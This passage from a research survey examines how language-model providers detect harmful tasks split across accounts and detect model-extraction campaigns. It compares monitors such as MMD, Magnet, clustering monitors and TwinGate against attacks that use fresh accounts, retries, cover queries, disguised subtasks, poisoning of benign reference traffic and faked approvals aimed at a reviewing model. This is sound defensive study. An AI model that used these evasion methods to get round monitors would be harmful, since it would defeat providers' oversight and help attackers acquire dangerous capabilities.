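or zero if *B* is larger than *D*. The defense that achieves this is crude. The provider tosses a biased coin once, and either refuses the cheapest part of every task to everybody or refuses nothing.

Sun's team calculated how many benign requests a provider would have to refuse to stop attackers, using a benchmark of 91 harmful programming tasks and 11,393 matched benign requests. The benign requests are for the same pieces of functionality, but nobody combines the answers. Stopping every harmful task would mean refusing 1,998 of the benign requests, or 17.5%. If the provider refused at most 1% of them, or about 114, attackers would still succeed about 94% of the time.

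### When benign users are recognizable

The provider can do much better if benign users return in groups that it recognizes. For example, if nearly all the benign requests for some network function come from a few companies whose programmers ask for it every week, the provider can serve those accounts and refuse the function to newcomers. This also refuses a few benign newcomers, but their number becomes small compared with the regular traffic.

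In the benchmark arrangement most favorable to the provider, each piece of functionality had one stable group of benign users, and attackers came through new accounts. The provider could stop every one-attempt attack by refusing about 0.8% of matched benign requests. The team also tested 800 random arrangements between this extreme and the one in which every benign user is a stranger. When the provider refused 1% of matched requests, attackers succeeded 80% of the time in the median arrangement, and between 36% and 91% of the time in nine tenths of the arrangements.

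Retries remove most of this advantage. An attacker refused as a newcomer can return through another new account, so the provider can stop the task only by refusing every attempt. Benign newcomers also try again, and each further refusal counts against the 1% limit. In the favorable arrangement, the attacker's success rate under that limit rises from zero after one attempt to 37% after two and 92% after sixteen.

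This increase depends partly on how one counts harm to benign users. Sun and colleagues show with a second formula that the limit no longer gets worse with retries if a benign user who fails sixteen times counts as one refused user instead of sixteen refused requests. A provider that cares more about how many customers it turns away than about how often it refuses them could therefore keep more of its protection. But it would still have to refuse some newcomers every time they asked, which would be hard to defend to an honest customer.

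Retries also defeat any defense that sometimes lets a request through. Suppose a task has four parts and each attempt at a part has a 30% chance of passing, independently of the others. The attacker completes the task less than 1% of the time with one attempt per part, 48% with five, and 99% with sixteen. To prevent this, the provider has to block at least one part every time, whatever wording or account the attacker uses, and then benign users cannot get that part either.

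The attacker can also learn from refusals, as in OARS, but the provider cannot tell from a refusal whether it has stopped an attacker or turned away a customer.

Sun's team measured this effect with Thompson sampling, a standard way of choosing among options with unknown success rates. The attacker tries different combinations of wording, accounts and cover requests, and increasingly uses those that have worked. Across 3,072 simulated settings, the median success rate was 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for an attacker who always used the same combination. An attacker who knew each combination's true success rate in advance reached 99.8%.

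The defenses stayed the same while the attacker learned, and the attacker had to send requests to learn. In the tests on practical monitors, it saw 2,048 decisions before settling on a strategy, far more than the few requests a single task needs. But an attacker can reuse what it learns on later tasks, and the strategy that worked best, sending every request from a new account with no cover requests, was easy to guess.

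### How practical monitors did

The team began with 500 synthetic tasks that ran only in an isolated test environment, and used nine of them to develop its procedure. A task qualified if two commercial models refused it, a local model without safeguards could not complete it alone, and the local model could complete it after sending two to six requests to the protected service. Of the remaining 491 tasks, 262 qualified, and 91 of those had at least ten matched benign requests for every attack request. Language models wrote the benign requests, and the team kept only those whose answers passed the same tests as the answers to the attack requests.

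The team allowed each defense to refuse 1% of matched benign requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. On the main test set, the best practical monitor within both limits let 97.6% of one-attempt attacks succeed. On task types the defenses had not seen, with about twelve matched benign requests per attack request, every monitor within the limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed after one attempt and 100% after two. An adapted version of the monitor by Brown and colleagues, which groups similar conversations from different accounts, blocked nothing.

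These monitors were not very good, so their failure is weaker evidence than the proofs. Four relied on a language model with 2 billion parameters that read only the first 400 characters of the current request. Nearly all the matched benign requests opened with a passage of background text longer than that, so the model almost never reached the question. The opening of that passage was also the same in every matched request and absent from the original attack requests, so some detectors could tell the two kinds apart almost perfectly. Those detectors did no better than chance once the team removed the text. The team also randomly reassigned which requests belonged to the attacker, which kept the flaw from inflating the monitors' results.

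The more informative test used a monitor with exact information about which piece of functionality each request supplied, so misclassified requests could not cause its failures. When it combined the requests of all accounts into one history, it stopped every attack but refused 22% of the matched benign requests. When it kept a separate history for each group of linkable accounts, it refused no benign requests, but every attacker who used a new account for each request succeeded. A third monitor, which also had information about who would combine the answers, stopped every attack and refused no benign requests.

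Results also depended on how many benign users asked for the same things. With one matched benign request for each attack request, one practical monitor cut the attack success rate to 40% when attackers had one attempt, but the rate rose to 84% when they had five. Protection may therefore be more realistic for specialized tasks whose parts few other people need. We don't know how common such tasks are, because public data don't show who combines answers or which accounts belong together.

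### Remedies outside the query stream

Sun and colleagues conclude that the provider has to add information or restrict what users can do with the answers. Reliable identity checks, payment records and reputation would help it link accounts. Rate limits and costly new accounts would make it harder to retry. The provider could also reserve some functions for approved users, or run code in its own restricted environment instead of handing it over. The team acknowledges that these measures make the service harder to use, and strong identity checks also reduce users' privacy.

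Charging for accounts deters copiers much more than people who split a harmful task. If every unlinkable account cost $10, an attacker who split a task into four requests, each from a new account, would pay $40, or $200 if each request took five attempts, each from a new account. A copier who sent 50,000 queries, 100 per account, would pay $5,000. A price high enough to stop someone determined to complete one dangerous task would also keep out many honest customers, so the provider would probably have to verify who the user is for such tasks.

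## Tests on language-model traffic: detecting attempts to copy

Copying a language model usually takes thousands of queries, so a monitor has far more evidence than it does against a split task. But the early detectors relied heavily on attack queries looking different from normal ones, and a general chatbot has no normal kind of input because its users paste in everything from exam questions to broken code.

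Large models learn from broad public data, and attackers can often get similar data. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *MISLEADER* that this undermines most existing defenses, which assume that attack queries look unlike the model's training data. Their own defense replaces the protected model with a group of models trained to be hard to copy, and it does not inspect queries.

Detectors compare queries using an encoder, which turns each query into a list of numbers called an embedding. Queries with similar meanings get similar embeddings.

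### Comparing a window with past traffic

The detector that Liu and colleagues published in June 2026 takes a window of 1,500 queries, from one account or many, and measures how far the window as a whole differs from past benign traffic. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard way of comparing two samples:

MMD² = mean *k*(*x*, *x′*) + mean *k*(*y*, *y′*) − 2 × mean *k*(*x*, *y*)

Here *x* and *x′* are different queries from the new window, and *y* and *y′* are different queries from a benign window. The function *k* scores how similar two embeddings are, from 1 for identical embeddings to near 0 for distant ones. If both windows come from the same traffic, queries are as similar across the windows as within them, and the result is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.5 within each window and 0.4 across them, the result is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.2.

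Setting the threshold requires no examples of attacks. The detector compares 1,000 pairs of benign windows and sets the threshold at the value that 95% of the results fall below. It then compares each new window with 20 benign windows and raises an alarm if the average result exceeds the threshold.

This rule should give a false positive rate of about 5%, but the measured rate was 0.3%. The averaging probably explains the difference, since an average of 20 comparisons varies less than the single comparisons that set the threshold. Comparing each new window with only one benign window gave a rate of 5.3%.

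The formula also shows how cover queries weaken detection. If a share *ρ* of the window comes from the attacker and the rest is ordinary, the expected MMD² is *ρ*² times its value for a pure attack. The random variation in the score shrinks as 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of queries, so detection depends on *nρ*², as in the general limit on hidden queries.

### Detection rates

Liu's team tested the detector on 14 pairs of attack and benign query sets. The attack queries came from four published attacks and included medical questions, reading-comprehension questions in a fixed template, and text based on Wikipedia. Most benign queries came from standard research datasets, such as film reviews and news articles.

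The table gives averages over all the pairs. The Mahalanobis method measures each query's distance from the center of benign traffic and averages the distances over the window. The PRADA and SEAT rows are for versions the team adapted to text.

| Detector | False positive rate | 5% attack queries | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% | Average detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90.5% |
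| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 99.0% | 100% | 88.9% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 97.9% | 100% | 77.5% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 66.3% | 77.8% | 49.3% |

MMD's 59.0% at a 5% share is an average over results that vary widely, from 100% on two of the pairs to 4% on two others. Much of this variation depends on how natural the attack queries are. One attack has two versions, both tested against the same four tasks. One version sends random sequences of words, and the other sends real Wikipedia text. At a 5% share, MMD caught 65% to 91% of the windows containing random words but 4% to 53% of those containing Wikipedia text.

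Shorter windows made diluted attacks almost undetectable. On five of the pairs, when attack queries made up 10% of the window, the detection rate fell from 93.6% with 1,500 queries to 4.8% with 100. When they made up 5%, it fell from 74.4% to 1.2%. Pure attacks remained easy to detect even in windows of 100.

We can use these figures to estimate how many accounts and queries an attacker needs to evade detection. Suppose the provider can't link accounts, and an attacker who needs 50,000 answers sends 10 attack queries and 90 cover queries from each account. The attacker needs 5,000 accounts and 500,000 queries, and would lose about 240 of the accounts. This is expensive for an individual but perhaps not for a company. The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 used about 24,000 accounts and averaged under 700 exchanges per account, less than half of a 1,500-query window.

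### PRADA and SEAT on text

The adapted versions of PRADA and SEAT use the same embeddings as MMD and set their thresholds from benign data. They also flag windows with unusually high or low scores, because attack text can be more or less varied than ordinary text. In a separate run, this change raised SEAT's average detection rate from 34% to 78%, though its false positive rate rose from 7% to 13%.

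PRADA was still erratic. When the attack queries were real Wikipedia text sent to a film-review classifier, it caught 69% of windows with 25% attack queries, none with 50%, and all with 100%. As the share of attack queries rose, the score may have moved from one side of the normal range to the other, falling within it at 50%.

Both detectors did worse when the team kept to the detectors' original designs. PRADA flagged 51.6% of benign streams and 49.0% of attack streams, and SEAT flagged 14.3% of benign streams and 15.0% of attack streams, so neither could distinguish attackers from customers. PRADA relies on the distances between benign queries following a bell curve, and there is no reason to expect that of ordinary text.

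MMD's designers adapted all the competing detectors, and the table compares them at different false positive rates. For example, a stricter threshold would have reduced the Mahalanobis method's false alarms, but also its lead at a 5% share. It is harder to explain the original designs' failure by tuning, because both flagged benign users about as often as attackers.

### An attacker who picks inconspicuous queries

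Liu's team tested adaptive attacks on one task, copying a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The original attack sends text based on Wikipedia. One adaptive version penalizes queries that raise the MMD score, and the other picks queries closer to benign traffic.

| Attack | Detection rate at a 5% share | Detection rate at 10% or more | Accuracy of copy | Agreement with target |
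|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 100% | 76.4% | 78.3% |
| Penalty on MMD score | 70% | 100% | 67.4% | 70.1% |
| Queries closer to benign traffic | 78% | 100% | 67.1% | 70.9% |

Guessing would be right about half the time on this task, so the copy lost roughly a third of its advantage over guessing, while the detection rate fell only from 84% to 70%. Even that drop may be partly due to chance. If each rate comes from 50 windows, as in each run of the main tests, the detector caught 35 windows instead of 42, a difference that could easily be random.

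However, this attacker was not very resourceful. Film reviews are easy to find online, and an attacker who sent real ones would look like an ordinary customer and probably get a better copy too, as attackers who used ordinary images did against image classifiers. The team acknowledges that stronger attackers could paraphrase their queries or choose from larger collections. The result therefore shows how much one method of evasion sets an attacker back, and an outsider might well find a method with a smaller disadvantage.

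### How well datasets stand in for real traffic

In 13 of the 14 pairs, the benign queries came from a research dataset with only one kind of text. This may be realistic for a company whose app sends a model only product reviews, but not for a general chatbot. Liu's team also split each benign dataset at random, using one part to set the threshold and the other to measure false alarms, so the two parts were similar. A real provider has to set its threshold using past traffic, which may differ from the traffic it later monitors.

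Khilar tested the same kind of detector on WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT, treating each IP address as an account. The thresholds were set using earlier weeks and should have produced false alarms in 1% of weeks, but MMD produced them in 11.6%.

MMD also caught fewer attacks than in Liu's tests, where it caught 93.7% of windows in which only 10% of the queries were attacks. In each simulated campaign, 50 accounts each sent as many queries as a typical user, making up at least 14% of the accounts in the window. MMD caught campaigns that sent math problems in 60% of weeks, coding tasks in 32%, and a broad mixture of instructions in 1%. When the false positive rate was lowered to 1% with hindsight, it still caught the math campaigns in 58% of weeks.

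Khilar got better results by looking for groups of accounts whose queries differ from ordinary traffic in the same direction. On 17 later weeks not used to design it, this detector caught the math campaign every week, with false alarms in 1.9% of weeks. When half of each account's queries were ordinary prompts, it still caught the campaign in 57% of weeks. But Khilar found no usable detector when attackers made up 2.5% or less of accounts, and on a large service they would normally make up far less than that.

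An alarm from this detector also doesn't show that anyone is copying the model. When ten benign accounts worked through a public set of math problems to evaluate the model, the detector flagged them every week. It responds to accounts that share an unusual topic, which can happen for many reasons.

### Attacks on the benign record

Every detector that learns from past traffic has another weakness, which is that the traffic may already contain the attack. When Liu's team replaced 1% of the benign reference queries with attack queries, MMD's detection rate at a 5% share fell from 60% to 31%. Replacing 5% of them cut the rate to 0.3%, and the detector wrongly flagged 63% of clean windows. A provider would notice so many false alarms but might not know their cause.

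An attacker could produce this contamination by starting small and growing slowly. In Khilar's tests, a campaign that grew during the weeks used to set the threshold cut the share of weeks in which the better detector succeeded from 98% to 32%. Khilar suggests keeping frozen copies of older traffic alongside the recent record. The older copies go out of date as users' habits change, so the provider has to compare the two and decide whether a shift is innocent.

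### What blending in costs the copy

Khilar also measured how much an attacker learns from inconspicuous queries, by training a small model on 3,000 answers from each type of campaign and testing it on school math problems. Openly sending math problems raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points. A mixture of real users' prompts, weighted toward math, evaded every detector but raised the score by only 2.2 points. Math problems that a language model had rewritten to sound like real users' prompts also evaded every detector and raised the score by 4.4 points, less than half the gain from sending math problems openly.

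How much an attacker loses by using inconspicuous prompts depends on what the attacker's model can already do. Another small model, which already had the skill and only needed to learn the answer format, gained 9.8 points from 100 prompts, and inconspicuous prompts worked just as well. Both results come from very small models and a single subject, and the covert campaigns gained only a handful of extra correct answers out of 400.

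An attacker who runs a chat service may not need to write convincing prompts, because they can forward real customers' requests to the target model and keep the answers. Khilar did not simulate this, but argues that no monitor could detect it from the queries alone if the forwarded requests had the same distribution as everyone else's. The attacker would, however, be limited to the requests customers made.

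### The October 2026 benchmark

In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested ten defenses against extraction. Only three of them, MMD, PRADA and SEAT, inspect queries. Another three alter answers to make them less useful for training, three hide a signal in answers that should reappear in a model trained on them, and one compares finished models to see whether one derives from another. The paper shares two authors with the MMD paper and a third with the survey of model extraction by Zhao, Li and colleagues.

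The team ran the query detectors against two attacks. The first sends prompts from a fixed pool, 80% of them real messages to chatbots and the rest questions from public datasets. The second starts with three questions and expands them into about a thousand using templates and follow-ups.

| Detector | False positive rate | Detection rate, fixed pool | Detection rate, generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
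| MMD | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| SEAT | 0% | 5% | 100% |
| PRADA | 25% | 5% | 0% |

The contrast is stark, but the test was small. Each attack supplied 20 windows of 50 queries, and the false positive rates come from four benign windows, so PRADA's 25% is a single false alarm. An observed rate of zero in four windows is compatible with a true rate as high as 53%. Longer windows, like those in the June tests, might also have revealed something in the fixed pool. But MMD caught all the generated questions with windows of 50, so the natural prompts must have looked much more like benign traffic.

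Four of the benchmark's six attacks send the same queries from the fixed pool and differ only in how they train the copy. A provider that sees only queries can't tell these four apart, so the detectors would do no better against one than another.

The benchmark results are mixed on whether natural prompts make worse copies. With one pair of models, the copy trained on the fixed pool of natural prompts answered 61.1% of test questions correctly, compared with 59.1% for the copy trained on generated questions. With another pair, the copy trained on natural prompts did worse, at 57.6% compared with 63.3%. In the first pair, 10,000 natural prompts gave no better accuracy than 100, which suggests that the smaller model already had most of the abilities the test measures.

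### When the permitted answers are enough

A copier who wants a harmful ability may not have to send harmful requests. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) trained an open model on answers that a safeguarded model was permitted to give. In one hazardous field, this closed about 40% of the capability gap between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model.

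A detector that looks for harmful content would find none in such a stream of requests, even if it examined many of them together. The harmful ability appears only in the copy, which the provider never sees. The provider could still look for signs of systematic collection. Because the copying worked better with more data, stopping the collection early would limit the gain. But an unusual concentration of harmless technical questions could equally come from a university course or a company building a specialized product.

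The timing of requests may also help the provider link accounts without judging the content of their queries. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) used the start and finish times of requests to find accounts run by the same software. However, a legitimate company that spreads its work over several accounts leaves the same traces.

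## Tests on language-model traffic: detecting misuse spread over many conversations

Statistics like MMD compare large samples, so they are of little use against a harmful task split into a few requests. Most monitors for split tasks instead pick out suspicious or related requests with a low-compute test, then have a language model read them together.

### How much splitting a task helps

Brown and colleagues built their 2025 benchmark to measure how much a safeguarded model helps an attacker who already has a weaker one. Existing question sets were unsuitable because they rarely triggered the safeguards. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The team therefore made its own questions in four steps.

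1. GPT-4.1 rewrote WMDP questions to make them more harmful.
2. The team kept a question only if several strong models that were willing to answer all chose the same answer.
3. It then dropped every question that Claude would answer.
4. Of the rest, it kept those that weak models without safeguards got wrong in at least four of five runs.

About 1% of the candidates were kept, leaving 50 biology questions. Answers were checked by agreement among models instead of by experts, so some of those marked correct may be wrong.

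The attacker's benefit is the score with the strong model's help minus the weak model's score alone. Alone, the main weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, did about as well as guessing. The attacker got 46% of the questions right when Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the pieces and 82% when Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Safeguards still stopped many of the pieces. GPT-5 answered 48% of them, compared with 1% of the original questions.

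Attackers with better models of their own gained less from outside help. Qwen2.5-72B scored 68% alone and 78% with GPT-5's help. Qwen3-235B scored 73% with or without GPT-5's help, although help from Gemini 2.5 raised its score to 85%. Monitoring for split tasks therefore matters most when the provider's model is much more capable than those attackers can download.

### Remembering what one user asked

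Llama-Guard, which checks prompts one at a time, performed poorly on the benchmark even after the team trained it on a fifth of the attack prompts. Its AUC reached 89% for jailbreaks but only 76% for decomposed tasks.

The team then had the monitor keep track of each user's queries. The simplest version reads the latest 30 or so. It worked when half of an attacker's prompts were harmful, but failed when the attacker added enough harmless prompts to push the harmful ones out of that window. The second version keeps the 30 prompts with the highest suspicion scores, however old they are, and has a language model judge whether together they suggest misuse. This raised the AUC from 71% to 86% with Llama-3-70B as the judge, but only from 76% to 79% with the smaller Llama-Guard. Enough harmless prompts still caused many more false alarms with every judge the team tried.

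The paper also reports that this second version copes well with extreme dilution. At settings that caught 90% of attackers, 13% to 19% of its alarms were right, even when only 1 in 4,000 of an attacker's prompts was harmful. That share is suspiciously steady across dilution levels. The main test used histories of 10 to 400 queries. If the histories here were no longer than that, most of the "attackers" at the most extreme dilution would have sent no harmful prompts, and the monitor could have caught 90% of them only by flagging nearly everyone. The paper's column of false positive rates doesn't show whether this happened, because every entry is actually the share of alarms that were wrong.

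### Following a conversation or a customer

Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed a lighter approach in 2025, in which a small model reads one conversation in order and checks whether the requests so far suggest a harmful goal. Sun and colleagues adapted this approach for their tests, using a monitor that evaluates a running summary and the current request.

Brown and colleagues tested a monitor that reads a single conversation. It caught nearly every attack split up within that conversation, at a modest false positive rate, but only about a fifth of attacks spread over separate conversations.

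Spreading a task out may also make the model more willing to help. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tried two harmful tasks on nine models, with 1,080 runs. The average success rate was 18.7% when all parts of the task were in one prompt, 26% when they came one after another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each had its own conversation. The increase did not occur with every model.

Their monitor, Magnet, keeps a record for each user across conversations. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack needs, such as a login form, an email template and hosting instructions for phishing. After each conversation, a language model reads the assistant's answers and marks which components they contain. Magnet ignores the user's stated purpose, which is easy to invent. It combines the marks so that a component stays on the record once it has appeared:

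record = *v*₁ OR *v*₂ OR … OR *v*ₙ

where *v*ⱼ is the list of marks from conversation *j*. The alarm goes off when the record contains a set fraction of the components for any one attack.

The test had 336 cases, and the published percentages fit an even split between attacks and benign cases. They correspond to these counts.

| Monitor | Attacks caught | Benign cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Each conversation separately | 75 of 168 (44.6%) | 3 of 168 |
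| The user's 20 most suspicious messages | 121 of 168 (72.0%) | 7 of 168 |
| Magnet | 126 of 168 (75.0%) | 6 of 168 |

Most of the improvement came from having any memory across conversations. Magnet caught five more attacks than the simpler memory and raised one fewer false alarm, a difference that could easily be chance. Magnet had a clearer advantage when the attacker filled the history with 25 copies of one conversation. It then caught 66% of 100 attacks, while the simpler memory caught 43%.

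The permanent record disadvantages long-term customers. An honest web developer might well ask for a login page, an email template and hosting instructions over a year, and the marks for these requests would never expire. The benign cases came from WildChat and from failed attacks, so they provide little evidence about someone who uses the same account for work every day. Isak and Dressman also assumed that attackers use one account and don't adapt.

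### Clustering requests from every account

Brown and colleagues published a monitor in May 2026 that looks for related requests across all accounts. It is meant for agents, which are language models that use tools and work through a task in many steps.

The team first built an attack to test it on. A coordinating model, gpt-oss-120b, divides a cybersecurity task into pieces, disguises them as ordinary engineering work and gives them to GPT-5.2 agents that each see only their own piece. The coordinator could solve none of ten hard tasks alone. With the agents it solved 37%, only slightly less than the 40% it solved when it didn't disguise the pieces. As in the 2025 benchmark, a stronger attacker gained less from the help. Another coordinator, GLM-5, solved 90% both alone and with disguised help.

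The monitor handles each request in six steps.

1. An ordinary monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An encoder turns the conversation into an embedding *e*. The system compares it with the center *c*ⱼ of each existing cluster of related conversations and finds the cluster with the highest similarity, *e* · *c*ⱼ.
3. If this similarity is below a threshold, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the existing one, whose center moves slightly toward it.
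4. The cluster stores the request with its score, removes duplicates and ranks its entries by suspicion.
5. The system calls a second model in two cases: when the request is suspicious but not enough to refuse outright, or when the cluster has collected enough suspicious entries. In the second case, the highest scores must add up to more than a threshold, so several moderately suspicious requests can trigger a review.
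6. The second model reads the request together with the cluster's most suspicious entries, and allows or refuses it.

Comparing a request with cluster centers is much faster than comparing it with every past conversation. About 99% of traffic had almost no extra delay, because the second model reads so few requests.

For the main test, the team hid 50 distributed attacks among benign conversations from public records of coding agents and web chats. It counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. The false positive rate is the share of benign conversations in which the monitor refused a request.

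| Benign conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Single conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Single conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Single conversation | 85.0% | 9.01% |

Clustering helped at every setting, though at the strictest one the difference was only about five campaigns out of 50. It helped most at the setting meant to catch 85% of campaigns, where it halved the false alarms. It also caught campaigns about 30% earlier.

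When the clustering monitor caught roughly 85% of campaigns, its false positive rate rose from about 3% with ten benign conversations per attack conversation to 4.3% with a hundred. The team acknowledges that the advantage over the single-conversation monitor also narrows as traffic grows, presumably because more harmless conversations end up in the same clusters as the attacks. A large provider would normally have far more than a hundred benign conversations for each malicious one.

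Counting a campaign as caught after one refusal overstates how well both monitors work, since a real attacker could reword the request and try again. The attack was also designed in advance to evade monitors that read one conversation at a time, and it did not adapt to the clusters.

### Two months of informed attacks

The team separately tested how attackers adapt to the monitor. Over two months, six people made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names. They could see the suspicion scores and which cluster each request had joined, and they could reset the monitor's memory. They targeted tasks that GPT-5.2 could solve but weaker attack models generally could not.

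They found two main weaknesses. Different vocabulary or file names could scatter one attack over several neighboring clusters, which delayed the review. Ambiguous requests could stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause false alarms. In response, the team let a request belong to several related clusters, and removed duplicates from the stored entries and ranked them. The six steps above include the second fix but, for simplicity, show a request joining only one cluster.

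Some attackers tried to fool the second model with faked approvals or faked verdicts from the safety system. The monitor caught this in 528 of 644 sessions (82%). It caught all 29 sessions in which attackers split a task within one conversation. According to the paper's conclusion, attackers who work hard to disguise their tasks, or who have strong jailbreaks, can still hide evidence and partly complete the tasks.

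### Reused jailbreaks leave a trace

The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, though the team had not designed it to. Attackers reused variants of the same jailbreak, even after switching user names. The variants fell into the same clusters, so the second model could read several of them together. The monitor flagged attackers more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose over the first few thousand tokens and then leveled off.

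Detecting a search for a working jailbreak by the similarity between attempts is the clearest parallel in language models to the early detectors of model stealing. The similarity can reveal the search even when no single attempt does. It also partly solves the problem of linking the attempts, because the monitor can group them by content without knowing that one person made them.

Attackers may not have to leave this trace, since a jailbreaker can rewrite a prompt completely. The six attackers knew how the clusters worked and still reused their prompts, which suggests that reuse is a strong habit, or at least convenient. But they averaged more than 30 attacks per session, and a program that rewrote every attempt might behave quite differently.

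The finding therefore gives good reason to expect that pooling traffic will catch people who share or reuse jailbreaks, but much less reason to expect that it will catch someone who knows about the pooling and has automated the rewriting of their jailbreaks.

### TwinGate: detection without account data

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further and assumes that the provider has no usable account data. Its monitor receives a single stream of anonymous requests and has to recognize the pieces of a harmful task from their content alone.

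Ordinary embeddings are poorly suited to this, because the pieces may concern quite different subjects. TwinGate therefore uses two encoders. One is a standard encoder that measures similarity of meaning. The team trained the other to place pieces of the same harmful goal close together, by minimizing this quantity for each harmful request *i*:

loss = −mean over *p* of log [ exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*ₚ / *τ*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*ⱼ / *τ*) ]

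Here *z* is a request's embedding, *p* runs over the other requests with the same harmful goal, *j* runs over all other requests in the training batch, and *τ* is a constant. The loss is small when requests with the same goal are close together and far from other requests. Benign requests appear only in the denominator, so training pushes them away from harmful ones without pulling them toward each other. A version trained to also pull benign requests together did far worse.

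When a new request arrives, TwinGate makes up to two comparisons.

1. If the standard encoder finds a nearly identical earlier request, TwinGate repeats the decision it made then.
2. Otherwise, it refuses the request if the trained encoder finds any earlier request with a sufficiently similar goal.

TwinGate allows any other request, and stores both embeddings and the decision. The first piece of an attack normally gets through, since there is nothing yet to match it with. So does any piece that closely resembles a request TwinGate has already allowed.

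The team collected 3.62 million requests, including pieces of about 8,700 harmful goals, and held back a tenth of the goals for testing. TwinGate refused at least one piece of 77% of the harmful goals, with a per-request false positive rate below 0.2%. The first refusal came at piece 2.65 on average, after the attacker had collected one or two answers.

A monitor based on Yueh-Han's design flagged more than 10% of benign requests in the same test. But that design depends on knowing which requests belong to one conversation, so anonymous traffic was probably an unfair test of it.

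### TwinGate against adaptive attackers

The adaptive tests used CKA-Agent, a program that splits a harmful task into pieces and tries new ones when earlier ones fail. The table shows how often it completed its tasks.

| Attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No defense | 99% |
| Unmodified attack against TwinGate | 9% |
| A language model rewrites every piece | 16% |
| Attacker has the trained encoder and optimizes against it | 18% |
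| Harmful pieces hidden in benign text | 2–10% |

More attempts did not noticeably help the attacker. TwinGate stores failed requests as well as successful ones, so each failure gives it another example to match later pieces against. The failed attempts helped the defender more than the attacker, whereas OARS used rejections to help the attacker against image detectors.

The attacks may have been weaker than they look. The team had also used CKA-Agent to make the harmful training data, so TwinGate had trained on attacks from the same program. When the team trained TwinGate without data from one of the three models that divide up the tasks, it did only slightly worse on that model's attacks, but those still came from CKA-Agent. The optimized attack moved each request away from earlier blocked requests, but TwinGate compares each request with all earlier ones, including pieces of the task that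 it allowed. An attacker who also moved requests away from those pieces might do better.

The paper gives two mathematical arguments that evasion must be hard. The first says that an attacker can fit only a limited number of pieces near a harmful goal without two of them being too similar. If *R* is the radius of the region around the goal, *r* the smallest safe angle between two pieces and *d* the number of dimensions, the limit is

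number of pieces ≤ (2*R* / *r*)*ᵈ*

With 2*R*/*r* = 3 and only ten dimensions, this limit allows about 59,000 pieces, so it doesn't stop someone who needs four. The second argument is that each earlier piece rules out a fraction *γ* of the possible next ones, so finding piece *i* takes about 1/(1 − *γ*)*ⁱ*⁻¹ attempts. That number grows exponentially, but with *γ* = 0.5 the fourth piece still takes only eight attempts.

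Waiting a long time between requests may work better for an attacker. One graphics card with 40 gigabytes of memory holds about six million requests, which TwinGate would fill in an hour at its top speed of 1,700 requests a second. TwinGate's solution is to merge similar old requests. In a test that spread the pieces of each attack as far apart as possible, detection held up well when the memory was a quarter the size of the whole stream, but got much worse when it was a tenth. A large service would have to store an enormous number of requests to remember a quarter of several months' traffic.

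TwinGate was among the monitors that failed in Sun and colleagues' later study of unlinkable accounts, although the version tested cut off long requests. Sun is also the first author of the TwinGate paper. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) describes another method that looks up earlier requests with the same hidden goal, and presents it as a way to choose cases for review rather than a complete defense.

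### Attackers, benign traffic and false alarms

The designers of these monitors also designed most of the attacks used to test them, as with the detectors of model stealing. The six people who attacked the clustering monitor were co-authors of the paper. Their test was still much more demanding than anything the designers of HODA or VarDetect tried, because the attackers had full information, spent two months on it, and forced real changes to the monitor. But Blacklight also did well against its designers' strongest attacks, and outsiders broke it a year later.

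The benign traffic was more varied than random pictures from a single dataset, but each test left out important kinds of customer. In the 2025 benchmark, benign users asked only for pieces of WMDP questions, which made them unusually hard to distinguish from attackers but unlike most real users. The clustering monitor's benign traffic came mostly from agents repairing software, using a terminal or browsing websites. It probably included few professional security testers, whose legitimate work most resembles the attacks. TwinGate's benign traffic excluded every request that Llama-Guard classified as unsafe, and so left out many of the innocent questions most likely to cause false alarms.

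None of these teams checked whether a threshold set in one month still worked in the next, although Khilar's test of MMD showed that it may not.

Even if the reported error rates are accurate, they are high for a large service. With a million benign conversations a day, the clustering monitor's lowest reported false-positive rate, 1.47%, would mean 14,700 wrongly interrupted conversations a day. The setting that caught 85% of campaigns would wrongly interrupt 43,000. Even at the lower rate, if attackers had 100 conversations a day and the monitor flagged them all, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. The second model has already reviewed the evidence before these alarms, so the provider would need another check to separate real attacks from false alarms.

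TwinGate's false-alarm rate of just under 0.2% is about a tenth of the clustering monitor's, but it applies to single requests. If false alarms were independent, a conversation with ten new requests would have up to a 2% chance of at least one (1 − 0.998¹⁰ ≈ 0.02), which is about the same as the clustering monitor's rate.

When TwinGate or the clustering monitor raises a false alarm, it refuses only one request, and the honest user can often continue. The 2025 design that stores a user's most suspicious prompts refuses everything the user sends after an alarm, so a false alarm effectively bans an honest user.

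## What has been observed on deployed systems

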